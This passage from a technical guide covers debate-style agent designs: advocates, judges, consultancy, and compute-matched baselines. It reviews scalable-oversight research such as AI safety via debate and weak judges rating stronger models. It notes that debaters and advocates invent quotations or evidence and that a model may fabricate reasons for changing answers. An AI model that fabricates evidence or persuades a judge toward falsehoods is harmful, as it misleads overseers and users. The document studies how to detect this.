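that matters to the question.
End with these lines:
ANSWER:
CHANGED: yes or no
NEW REASON: state it, or write NONE"
```

The program can end the exchange when every voice writes NONE. If a voice changes its answer without giving a new reason, the program restores that voice's earlier answer. A model can invent a reason to fill the last line, so the developer should read a sample of the changes and check that each reason is true and was missing from the original case. If the voices still disagree after one exchange and have nothing new to add, the program should pass the disagreement to the judge unchanged.

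## Reaching a verdict from opposed arguments

When the voices still disagree after an exchange, the agent has to settle on one answer. A judge can pick a side, the voices can vote, or a final model call can merge their positions. The choice of method matters most when only one voice is right.

### What happens to a lone correct voice

Suppose three voices answer Liang and colleagues' question about the rolling circle. Two say it turns three times, and one says four and explains why. A vote returns three, however good the explanation is. A judge can return four only if it recognises that the explanation is sound. A synthesis could also return four, but a model told to reconcile the voices may write "between three and four", which is wrong and which no voice argued for.

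Synthesis works better when the positions are compatible or the answer lies on a scale. For example, a buyer can address both the risk of a repair and the risk of losing the car by getting it inspected and offering the seller a deposit.

A vote makes sense only if the voters are free to choose their answers. Advocates vote for the sides they were assigned, so if both oppose the draft, it always loses two to one. A developer who wants a vote should instead have several judges read the cases and vote separately.

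Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared several ways for a panel to decide. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. The judges were three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some prompted with a true belief about the topic and some with a false one. This kept accuracy near 50%, so only the differences between methods are informative. Panels that voted were right 53.8% of the time, while panels that had to reach a consensus were right 44.0% of the time. A judge in the minority changed its answer 25.1% of the time when the panel only discussed the question, and 53.8% of the time when the panel had to agree.

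Discussion also favoured wrong answers when the judges were copies of the same model. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A developer with only one model therefore has good reason to have the judges decide without discussion.

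In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024), jurors read anonymous arguments for each of two chatbot replies, then voted separately on which reply was better. One juror matched people's preferences 72.5% of the time, five jurors 81.3%, and five jurors with personas such as a retired ethics professor 85.1%. A single judge with no debate also scored 72.5%. Either the debate did not help a lone juror, or the researchers reused the score from the run without debate. In the second case, the increase to 81.3% includes any gain from the debate as well as the gain from adding jurors.

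### Why true claims should be easier to defend

A judge gains from hearing both sides only if the true side wins more often than the judge would have been right alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives a reason to expect this, the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper's proposal, which depends on this claim, is to train AI systems through debate when people can't check their answers directly. Two agents each give an answer, which may be the same, and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins.

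One of their examples is about counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million, but suppose Alice says there are 78,500. Bob asks how many are below 500,000. The true counts for the two halves are 41,538 and 36,960, so Alice has to misstate at least one of them to reach her total. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 steps they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add up Alice's figures and check whether that number is prime, instead of counting all the primes.

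Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory. Suppose Alice makes a statement about a question, Bob replies, and a judge with limited computing time gives a verdict. Alice can guarantee a win if some statement would make the judge side with her whatever Bob replies. With more turns, perfect debaters can lead such a judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

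The proof assumes perfect play and a judge that can check the final step. Prompted voices don't play perfectly, and many questions don't reduce to one checkable step. Assigning sides can also force a voice to defend a falsehood even when the model would have given the right answer, a problem the original game avoids.

Evidence from people suggests that true claims are more persuasive than false ones only under some conditions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when listeners had little confidence in their own answers. False claims were less persuasive only when listeners were already confident of the truth. True claims may therefore have the smallest advantage when a judge is unsure and most needs help.

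### Debate compared with consultancy

Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. In the usual version, the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultancy on questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The judge could not read the story, but the debaters and consultants could. They argued for three rounds, and a program marked which of their quotations appeared in the story.

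| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Making debaters more persuasive raised the judge's accuracy, while making consultants more persuasive lowered it. A consultant argues alone, so no one contradicts it when it has the wrong answer.

Debate helped so much here because it gave the judge evidence. The model was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story itself, compared with 76% when it relied on a debate. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct.

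*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 debating and four models judging. Debate again beat consultancy. When only the debaters could read an article, most judges did better with a debate than without help, but they did better still when they could read the article themselves.

On questions where the debaters had no article hidden from the judge, debate brought little or no gain over letting the judge answer directly. When Gemini Pro 1.5 judged debates between copies of itself on these questions, which is the arrangement closest to one model arguing with itself, debate made it less accurate. The judge already knows what the debaters know, so the debate gives it little new information, and one side always presents a well-written case for the wrong answer.

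### Later replications

More recent experiments show that debate can help without a hidden document, but the judge still needs to get something it lacks. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, where nobody had one, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. It changed little with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The topics were deliberately unfamiliar, so the debaters probably knew much more about them than the readers did.

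Results for model judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Having a debater with more knowledge than the judge is therefore not enough if the judge can't identify the sound argument.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates when debate works. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. A critic, another copy of that model, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge that could see the whole problem decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, which had no critic.

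The critic improved the judge's macro-F1 score by about 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, which tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a developer could test whether the critic spots wrong solutions better than the judge before building a debate.

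A critic that shares the judge's weights has no built-in advantage, but a developer can give it one by letting it run code, search more documents or work on the problem longer. For example, if a car's records run to 400 pages, each advocate can search them and quote the relevant lines, and a program can check the quotations. The judge should read the records itself if they fit comfortably in its prompt.

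These experiments also support keeping the exchange short. Elasky and colleagues got almost all the benefit from the critic's opening statement, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the strongest alternative to debate was *double consultancy*, where the judge reads one argument for each side with no exchange between them. The separate-call skeleton is close to double consultancy when the optional exchange is left out.

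### A user's advocate without an opponent

An agent whose only advocate argues for the user resembles a consultancy in which the user chooses the side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. It also notes that human consultants caused many of the judge's errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

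The risk also exists when the consultant argues for the answer the model itself prefers. Kenton and colleagues found that the judge was then equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge did somewhat worse when the preferred answer was right but much better when it was wrong.

A simple calculation shows what this means for a user's advocate. Let *u* be the share of yes-or-no questions on which the user is right. The judge accepts the advocate's case with probability *A* when the user is right and *B* when the user is wrong. Its accuracy is

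*A*·*u* + (1 − *B*)(1 − *u*)

Suppose that without an opponent the judge accepts 80% of cases either way, and that an opponent lowers *A* to 75% and *B* to 30%.

| Share of users who are right | No opponent | With an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 74.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 72.5% |
| 30% | 38% | 71.5% |

Without an opponent, the agent's accuracy depends heavily on how often its users are right. Users may also become overconfident in the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. The consultancy tended to raise their confidence whether or not they were right.

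Showing the judge the draft and its reasons helps, but these can't include replies to points the user's advocate raises later. The devil's advocate can't be relied on to rebut those points, since it may also argue for the user's side. When the draft disagrees with the user, the developer should therefore assign another voice to answer the user's advocate.

### Arguing with and against the model's own leanings

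A judge may also favour the side it already agrees with. Carro and colleagues tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), using questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their views several times, reworded the questions, and kept the 145 on which each model's view stayed consistent. The models then debated one another, arguing sometimes for their own view and sometimes against it, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winner.

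All four models were more persuasive when arguing for their own view. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it usually rated the ones against that model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

Carro and colleagues take the first result as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. Another explanation is that the judge shared many of the debaters' views. Many questions were one-sided, such as whether to mock a stranger's height. When both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. Shared views would also explain how the better-rated arguments could lose.

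In an agent built on one model, the judge and the voices have the same leanings. The judge may therefore rule against a user who disagrees with the model's usual view, even when the user has a good case. The developer can check for this by giving the judge equally strong cases for both sides of some open questions and seeing whether it keeps choosing the model's usual side.

The 2025 study also found that the judge favoured the second speaker when the debaters took turns. Each pair of models had 290 such debates, so the second speaker would be expected to win about 145 by chance. It won significantly more than that in five of the six pairs. The second speaker could answer everything its opponent had written, but its opponent had no chance to answer its last argument.

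Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers assigned sides. The first speaker chose its side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with its own view, and it often switched sides to suit that judge. The second speaker got the opposite side, which was often the first speaker's real view. The researchers told the actual judge to be objective, and it may have shared that view.

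Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between debaters taking turns and writing at the same time. But because they randomised which side was correct, a preference for the second speaker would have helped right and wrong answers about equally often, so average accuracy could hide it. They also found that judges often favoured one position in the transcript, especially in debates. The cases therefore still need to be tested in both orders.

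### A worked example from essay scoring

The essay-grading system in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* has a judge as well as an advocate and a sceptic. In outline, the three prompts are:

The advocate receives an essay and the scoring guide for one quality. It must show how the essay meets the guide, using passages as evidence, without giving a score or mentioning weaknesses.

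The sceptic receives the essay, the scoring guide and the advocate's argument. It must show where the essay falls short, using passages as evidence, without giving a score or mentioning strengths.

JUDGE
Receives: essay, scoring guide, both arguments
Weigh the arguments against the guide.
Give a whole-number score within the allowed range.
```

Synthesis suits this task because an essay with both strengths and weaknesses can deserve a middling score. The scoring guide also gives the judge a standard that doesn't depend on which argument is more persuasive. However, the sceptic always speaks last, so scores could be too low if the judge favours the last speaker. The researchers studied whether the probabilities GPT-4o mini gave to its own words could predict the quality of the two arguments, but they did not evaluate the judge's scores.

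GPT-5 mini rated each argument from 1 to 3 for reasoning, use of evidence and how well it followed instructions. An argument with a serious fault, such as an invented passage, scored zero overall. The researchers then compared these ratings with the probabilities of the words and word parts in each argument.

The probabilities correlated moderately with the advocate's quality, at best 0.38 and 0.32 on two sets of essays, and weakly with the sceptic's, at best 0.21 and 0.20. Despite the paper's title, the median probability over the whole argument predicted the advocate's quality better on one set than the probabilities of the first few tokens did.

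The opening was more useful for detecting serious faults in the advocate's arguments. Given one faulty and one sound argument, the best signal would rank them correctly 85% of the time on one set and 76% on the other, compared with about 63% for the sceptic. The published correlations suggest that arguments with high probabilities in the first few tokens tended to have more serious faults, so a confident opening isn't a sign of a good argument.

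The advocate exaggerated weak evidence or invented evidence, while the sceptic's most common failure was discussing the placeholders that replaced names in the essays, despite an instruction not to. A program can catch invented quotations and forbidden topics by searching the text, but finding exaggeration requires reading the argument. None of these measurements show whether an argument supports the right score, because the rater had instructions not to consider that. A developer with access to token probabilities could use them to choose arguments for a closer check, but the judge shouldn't treat the probabilities as evidence.

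### A procedure for the verdict

The judge's call can guard against several of these problems at once. The program first replaces any labels that show which case is the user's with neutral numbers. It then runs this prompt twice, reversing the order of the cases the second time:

```
JUDGE
Receives: question, background, possible answers, numbered cases
"The writers were told to argue for these cases, so neither
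confidence nor the number of cases on a side is evidence.
Find the claim that each case depends on most. Check it against
the background, or by calculation.
Choose an answer only if a checked claim supports it over
the others. Otherwise write UNDECIDED.
End with these lines:
ANSWER:
DECISIVE REASON:
HOW IT WAS CHECKED:
WHAT WOULD CHANGE THE ANSWER:"
```

The program accepts an answer if the judge chooses it in both runs and the decisive reason passes a check. For this check, the program should search the background for any quotation and redo any calculation. If the judge chooses different answers, the program records the verdict as undecided. Comparing the two runs catches verdicts that depend on the order of the cases, but not errors that the judge makes both times.

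Asking the judge for a reason may not make it more accurate. Kenton and colleagues found that reasoning step by step before the verdict either made no significant difference to accuracy or lowered it, although their judges were models from 2024 or earlier. The reason is mainly there to give the program and the user something to check.

Allowing a verdict of "undecided" can make the remaining answers more reliable. When Khan and colleagues counted only the debate verdicts in which people were at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and people were right on 94% of them. A model's stated confidence may be less reliable than a person's, so the procedure relies on agreement between runs and a reason that has been checked.

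A developer who allows "undecided" verdicts should count the right answers this withholds as well as the wrong answers it prevents. Suppose a judge that must always answer gets 76 of 100 questions right. When it can return "undecided", it answers 80 and gets 68 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 76% to 85%, but it withholds 8 right answers to avoid 12 wrong ones. That is a good trade for medical advice but may not be for a quiz.

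An undecided verdict should still help the user. If the judge can't tell whether the car's gearbox is sound, the agent can say that an invoice for a recent replacement would settle the matter and ask whether the seller has one. If the user has to decide tonight, the agent can give the draft's recommendation and say that the arguments did not settle the question.

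## Testing whether the voices beat plain reasoning at equal cost

Suppose an agent with a draft, two advocates and a judge gets 74 of 100 test questions right, and the same model answering once gets 70. The arguments may not explain the four extra correct answers, because the agent called the model four times, and models usually do better with several attempts or longer reasoning, even without a debate. A fair test compares the agent with the same model given equal computation but no assigned viewpoints.

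### Splitting an apparent gain in two

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of asking a model several times from the effect of letting its copies discuss their answers. Five copies of a small model answered each question, read one another's answers, revised twice and then voted. For comparison, the researchers also took a vote on the five first answers. They tested two models on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense.

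| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 0.670 |
| Vote on the five first answers | 0.747 |
| Vote after the debate | 0.715 |

Compared with one answer, the debate seems to add 0.045. In PACE, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi splits that figure into two parts:

(debate − one answer) = (vote − one answer) + (debate − vote)

0.045 = 0.076 − 0.031

Asking five times and taking a vote raised the score by 7.6 points, and the discussion that followed lowered it by 3.1 points. (Both changes were calculated from unrounded scores.) The vote also took less compute than the debate, because it used only answers that the debate needed anyway.

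Much of the loss came from arithmetic. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, got 99% of the arithmetic questions right by voting and 76% after debating. Without those questions, the average loss from debating shrinks to about 1.2 points. Debating also beat voting in six of the 14 combinations of model and question set. The results show that the gain over a single answer came from having five answers, not that debating always does harm.

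Choi and colleagues then tried to stop the copies from abandoning good answers. In one version, a copy kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. This raised Qwen's average after two exchanges from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the 76.9% it got by voting without debate. When the copies were given different personas, such as a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist, voting still beat debate on grade-school maths, by 93.7% to 80.3%. On medical questions, where the personas included a doctor and a psychologist, debate beat voting by 84.2% to 82.4%.

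### What a baseline can prove

A baseline can be informative even if it uses a different number of tokens from the voices. If it uses no more tokens than they do and is at least as accurate, the voices' token use isn't justified. To credit the voices with a gain, though, a developer has to show that they beat a baseline that used at least as many tokens. The vote on first answers used less computation than the debate, so it can count as evidence against the debate in the combinations where the vote tied or won. In the six where the debate was ahead, its extra computation could explain the difference, so the comparison can't establish a benefit from debating.

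By this rule, even one quick answer is sometimes enough to rule out a gain. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* tested its opposed voices and judge on a 7-billion-parameter model called Pangu, with long reasoning switched off:

| Method | Difficult arithmetic problems | Science questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 61.7% | 86.9% | 84.2% |
| Opposed voices and a judge | 48.4% | 82.5% | 78.7% |
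| Criticise the answer, then revise it | 67.8% | 91.8% | 89.0% |

The opposed voices did worse than one direct answer on all three tasks. They also used the most tokens of the four multi-call methods tested on the science questions, the task where the researchers compared token use. Criticism followed by revision did better than the opposed voices on every task and used far fewer tokens in that comparison. These results come from one small model, but the opposed voices are close to the design a builder might copy. A developer would have found the problem by comparing them with one direct answer, the test that takes the least compute.

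Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the same rule to nine published studies covering 516 multi-agent arrangements. Some of the studies compared an arrangement with both a single answer and several independent samples. The arrangement beat the single answer in 123 of these comparisons, but in 53 of those 123 it only matched or did worse than the independent samples. Only 15 of those 53 gains over the single answer were clearly larger than chance would explain, so small tests as well as weak baselines had made the arrangements look good.

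Across 474 comparisons with a baseline that sampled or shared some resource limit, the multi-agent arrangements were on average 4.2 points less accurate. This average is not an estimate for the whole field, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, one study supplied 180 of the 516 arrangements, and some arrangements were not debates. Against baselines that shared a resource limit, the average loss was only 1.2 points. Three earlier audits of debate in the collection had fairly similar results, with debates beating the sampled baseline in only 17% to 21% of each audit's comparisons.

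*Think More or Read More?* (2026) found a similar result in a larger comparison of debate and self-consistency, covering 980 settings with equal token budgets. Self-consistency did at least as well in 93% of them, and debate did significantly better in 0.5%. Self-consistency's advantage was largest when tokens were scarce, because a debater has to use part of its budget to read what the others wrote, and it nearly disappeared when the budget was generous.

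### A debate with irrelevant messages

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment with Llama-3.1-8B on 250 hard exam questions. Five copies of the model answered each question, then debated for two rounds. In a placebo version, the program replaced each message from another copy with text about a different question, cut or repeated to match the original message's length.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
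|---|---|---|
| One answer | 40.8% | 1,172 |
| Vote of 16 samples | 58.1% | 13,982 |
| Debate | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 55.0% | 19,144 |

The debate scored 16 points higher than a single answer, but the vote beat the debate by 1.5 points with fewer tokens. When the researcher later added samples to the vote to match the debate's full token budget, its lead grew to 2.6 points. With 250 questions, the uncertainty is considerable, and the planned analysis is compatible with anything from a 6.5-point loss to a 3.5-point gain for the debate.

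The placebo result is more striking because real messages raised the score by only 1.7 points more than irrelevant ones, or about four questions. Most of the debate's advantage over one answer apparently didn't depend on the copies reading anything useful.

### Why talking adds computation but not information

A theorem in PACE explains why voices with the same material have so little to tell each other. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *S* the material that every voice receives, and *X*₁ to *X*ₖ the material that only one voice receives. Let *H* be the transcript of the exchange. The expression I(*Y*; *X* | *S*) measures how much *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already has *S*. The theorem states:

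If I(*Y*; *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ | *S*) = 0, then I(*Y*; *H* | *S*) = 0.

If the voices' private material contains no information about the answer beyond what's in the shared material, neither does the transcript. A voice writes each message from the shared material, its own material, earlier messages and some randomness in how the model picks words. The whole transcript therefore comes from the shared and private material plus randomness. The randomness is unrelated to the correct answer, and processing the material can't add information about the answer that it didn't already contain.

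The theorem assumes a reader who can draw every possible conclusion from the material, which real models can't do. For example, the number 8,633 contains all the information needed to find its prime factors, 89 and 97, but finding them takes work. Voices can do such work, and so can a longer reasoning trace or more samples. Only experiments, not the theorem, can show which of these uses tokens best. The theorem also assumes that no voice brings in outside information. A voice that runs code or searches the web can do so, but then the plain baseline should have the same tools.

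Suppose only the user's advocate has notes from an earlier conversation, in which the car buyer mentioned a sister who repairs gearboxes for a living. The advice might depend on this detail, which the advocate can pass on. But a plain call could also use the notes if the program supplied them. The developer should therefore compare the agent with one plain call that receives all the same material. Otherwise, the developer would mistake the benefit of the notes for a benefit of having an advocate.

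The message-sorting prompt described earlier sends the user's facts to every call but sends the user's opinion only to the advocate. An opinion is informative to the extent that users who hold it tend to be right, but a judge who relies on that is deferring to the user. It is better for the advocate to bring out the user's reasons.

Private material also helps only if the voices share it. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, five copies had to choose the best of four candidates on ten criteria. All five saw the four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, but each saw only two of the six that favoured the right one. After debating, the copies chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 7.7% for a vote of five copies with the same partial information. But random guessing would have scored 25%, and the debate with irrelevant messages scored 24.8%. One call with all ten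 criteria scored 92.5% and used about a thirtieth of the debate's tokens.

The copies had mostly failed to pass on what they knew. Every copy mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of the questions. A stronger model might do better, but the simplest fix is to put the relevant facts in the judge's prompt. If a developer has to give some material to only one advocate, they should instruct it in its brief to list every relevant fact, and have the program check the list against the source.

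### How many samples make a fair match

For a debate in which every voice answers in every round, PACE gives the number of independent samples that would use the same number of tokens:

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

- *K* is the number of voices.
- *T* is the number of rounds, including the round of first answers.
- *r* is the share of one sample's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to reads. If the prompt has *c* tokens and the answer ℓ, then *r* = ℓ/(*c* + ℓ).

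The term *KT* counts the calls. In each call, the model reads the prompt and writes an answer. The rest accounts for the voices reading each other's messages. In every round after the first, each of the *K* voices reads *K* − 1 messages.

With three voices, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, the formula gives

*k* = 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 9

If the prompt and each answer are 300 tokens long, the six calls use 3,600 tokens. In the second round, the voices read a total of six messages, which adds 1,800 tokens. The total of 5,400 equals nine separate samples of 600 tokens each, so a vote among only three answers would be much too small a baseline to show that the voices improve reasoning.

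Papers differ in how they count rounds. Choi and colleagues count only the rounds after the first answers, so their two-round debate has *T* = 3 in this formula. With *r* = 0.5, matching the tokens used by their five copies would take 35 samples instead of five.

The formula also assumes that voices read only the previous round's messages. If they reread every message from all earlier rounds, including their own, the number of samples becomes *KT* + ½*K*²*T*(*T* − 1)*r*. For five voices, three rounds and *r* = 0.5, that is 52.5 samples. Logging the tokens is safer than relying on either formula. Ferreira and colleagues compared their three-copy debates with nine samples, but the debates used 3.4 times as many tokens, so matching them would have taken about 31 samples. Even with fewer tokens, the nine samples averaged 84.8% across four tasks, compared with 84.4% for the debates and 80.4% for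 single answers.

The formula doesn't fit an agent with a draft, two advocates and a judge, because its calls do different jobs and receive different material. In the earlier cost example, the four calls used 9,200 input tokens and 1,200 output tokens, for a total of 10,400. One plain answer would use 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, for a total of 2,300. The agent uses about 4.5 times as many tokens, so five samples of the plain answer would be a fair baseline for claiming a gain.

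The answer can depend heavily on what the developer counts. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes a method of checking mathematical proofs that reads far more than it writes. The method uses as many tokens as about 8 samples if only written tokens are counted, but as many as 19 if tokens read are included. Providers often charge more for written tokens and less for text that the model has already processed, so a developer who cares about the bill should compare prices. One who cares about waiting time should measure it separately.

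Voting works when the answer is a date or a multiple-choice option, but five written recommendations about a car may all differ. For questions like that, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a baseline in which the model writes several independent answers, then selects or combines them in one more call. If this does as well as the advocates and judge with the same amount of compute, the assigned sides weren't necessary.

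### Comparing a single script with a long trace

Single-script deliberation needs a different main baseline, because it involves no rereading and produces no independent answers. The script is longer than a quick answer, so the developer should compare it with a plain reasoning trace of the same length that uses the same material but has no assigned sides. If the script does better than this trace, the roles may have helped, but if it only beats a short answer, the extra writing might be the whole explanation.

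Tran and Kiela (2026) made this kind of comparison for separate calls in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Their questions required combining several facts. One version of the agent reasoned in a single trace, while others split the same thinking-token limit across several calls. In the debate version, two voices answered and then criticised each other. In the version with roles, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic worked separately. A final call then combined the results. The table shows averages across four models and two sets of questions.

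| Limit on thinking tokens | One trace | Debate | Assigned roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

At 1,000 tokens the single trace was about three points ahead, and at 10,000 the methods scored nearly the same. At 100 tokens the debate looks much better, but that limit left little room to reason, and Google's models didn't stay within it. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported usage was 84 thinking tokens for a single trace and 310 for a debate.

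The same problem affects the debate's best result. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% on the harder questions by debating and 41.9% with a single trace, but the reported thinking tokens were 4,644 for the debate and only 1,526 for the single trace. Tran and Kiela also tried a single-trace prompt that told the model to identify ambiguities, propose interpretations and choose among them before answering. With this prompt, the model scored 45.5% and its reported use rose to 2,260 tokens. This removed most of the debate's advantage, and chance could explain the remaining difference.

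These token counts are doubtful. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reported number was sometimes nearly five times what the visible reasoning could account for. A builder also can't assume that equal token limits lead to equal use. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that a call meant to produce longer reasoning used 1,120 tokens, slightly fewer than the ordinary answer.

A plain baseline for the single script could use a prompt like this:

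```
PLAIN LONG ANSWER
Receives: everything the single script receives
"Work through this question before you answer.
Say what is unclear, consider the plausible answers,
and check each step that the conclusion depends on.
Write about {length of the script} words of reasoning,
then give the final answer."
```

The developer should measure the length of the model's output, including any hidden reasoning that the provider reports. If the model keeps stopping early, it is better to run several traces until the total lengths match, and then vote on the answer, than to make the model pad its text.

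Separate calls may have an advantage when the material is corrupted. When Tran and Kiela masked 70% of the words given to a Qwen model, a team that solved the question in steps scored 23.1% and a single trace scored 22.0%. With less damage, the single trace did as well or better. The team had no opposing voices, so this result is at most a reason to include some messy documents in the test.

### A win and a loss that need correcting

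*MADIAVE* reports a rare case in which debate beat voting at an equal number of calls. The task was to identify attributes of 1,610 products, such as the shape of a necklace, from a photograph and a title. Using ten calls each, two copies of GPT-4o debating for five rounds scored 87.9%, and a vote of ten separate runs scored 86.7%. The debate's calls had longer inputs, so the two methods were matched on calls but not on tokens.

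The 87.9% figure also doesn't seem to come from one five-round debate. It equals the average of the best round's score in each of the five product categories, such as the fifth round for clothing and the second for footwear. A developer can't choose the best round without knowing the right answers. In the paper's results for each number of rounds, the five-round debate scores 86.8%, about two products ahead of the vote.

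The two-round version is the better evidence for debate. It scored 87.4% with only four calls, a lead of 0.7 points, or about 12 products. Luck probably helped, because this was the best of seven combinations of rounds and copies, but the test is worth repeating on new products.

Ferreira and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction in September 2026. Their debates at first scored 1.84 points below an equal number of samples, but most of that deficit came from the context-window overflow described earlier. In some of one model's seven-copy debates, at least 93% of the final answers were empty. The deficit fell to 0.30 points when they left out the affected runs, and to 0.06 when they reran them with a larger window.

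On the hardest questions, debate seemed to have an edge over sampling until the researchers found that a different limit, a cap on output length, had cut the sampled answers short. Developers should therefore count empty and unfinished answers separately for each version before comparing scores. If one version has many more of them, the comparison measures differences in technical settings rather than in reasoning.

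### A test plan

Before testing, the developer should write down the main outcome, the main baseline and the smallest gain that would justify using the voices, such as a three-point rise in accuracy over a vote that uses the same number of tokens. They can adjust the prompts on one set of questions but need new questions for the test. In a simulation by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi with 20 arrangements that had no real advantage, a naive test produced a false positive 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a procedure that accounted for the search among arrangements.

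Every version should then answer the same questions with the same model, documents and tools:

| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| One plain answer | Whether the voices do any harm that is easy to see |
| Equal-cost samples, with a vote or a selecting call | Whether the voices beat more attempts |
| Equally long plain trace | Whether the roles in a single script beat more thinking |
| User's advocate replaced by a plain answer | What the user's advocate adds |
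| Devil's advocate replaced by a plain answer | What the devil's advocate adds |
| Exchange replaced by private revision | What reading the other side adds |
| Advocates' arguments taken from other questions | Whether the content of the arguments matters |

Replacing a voice tests its value better than deleting it, because deletion also reduces the computation. If accuracy stays the same when a plain second answer replaces the user's advocate, any benefit from the advocate came more from the extra attempt than from its viewpoint. The developer should still log the tokens, since the replacement may be longer or shorter.

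If the program stores the first answers of voices that can choose freely, the developer can take a vote on them without extra calls. If it also stores the later answers, the developer can estimate the accuracy above which another round does harm.

Besides accuracy, the developer can measure the user's influence by running the paired prompts with opposite opinions on every version. They can measure robustness by asking each question in two wordings and counting the questions that the agent gets right both times. Average accuracy can stay the same even when the agent's answers are unstable, because a change in wording may correct some answers and make as many others wrong.

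The number of questions depends on how often two versions differ. Let *d* be the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right, and δ the smallest difference in accuracy worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation for the number of questions is

*n* ≈ 7.85 × *d*/δ²

A pilot with 50 questions gives a rough value for *d*. If *d* is 15%, the developer needs about 120 questions to detect a difference of ten percentage points, 470 for five points and 1,310 for three. A few dozen questions can reveal a voice that switches sides or a judge that makes good answers worse, but they are too few to show that the voices produce a modest gain.

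The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of questions in advance and analyse the results once. Checking the results at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant one would raise the chance of a false gain from 5% to about 14%. The developer can stop early for technical faults, such as empty answers, but should then fix the fault and restart every affected version.

Finally, the developer calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the voices and the main baseline. One way is to draw questions at random from the test, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, and then recalculate the difference. The developer repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

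The developer should keep the voices if the whole interval is above the smallest worthwhile gain and the baseline used at least as many tokens as the voices. They should drop the voices if the whole interval is below that gain and the baseline used no more tokens than the voices, unless the voices improved another outcome chosen in advance. If the interval includes the smallest worthwhile gain, the result is inconclusive, and the developer can use the cheaper version while planning a larger test with new questions.
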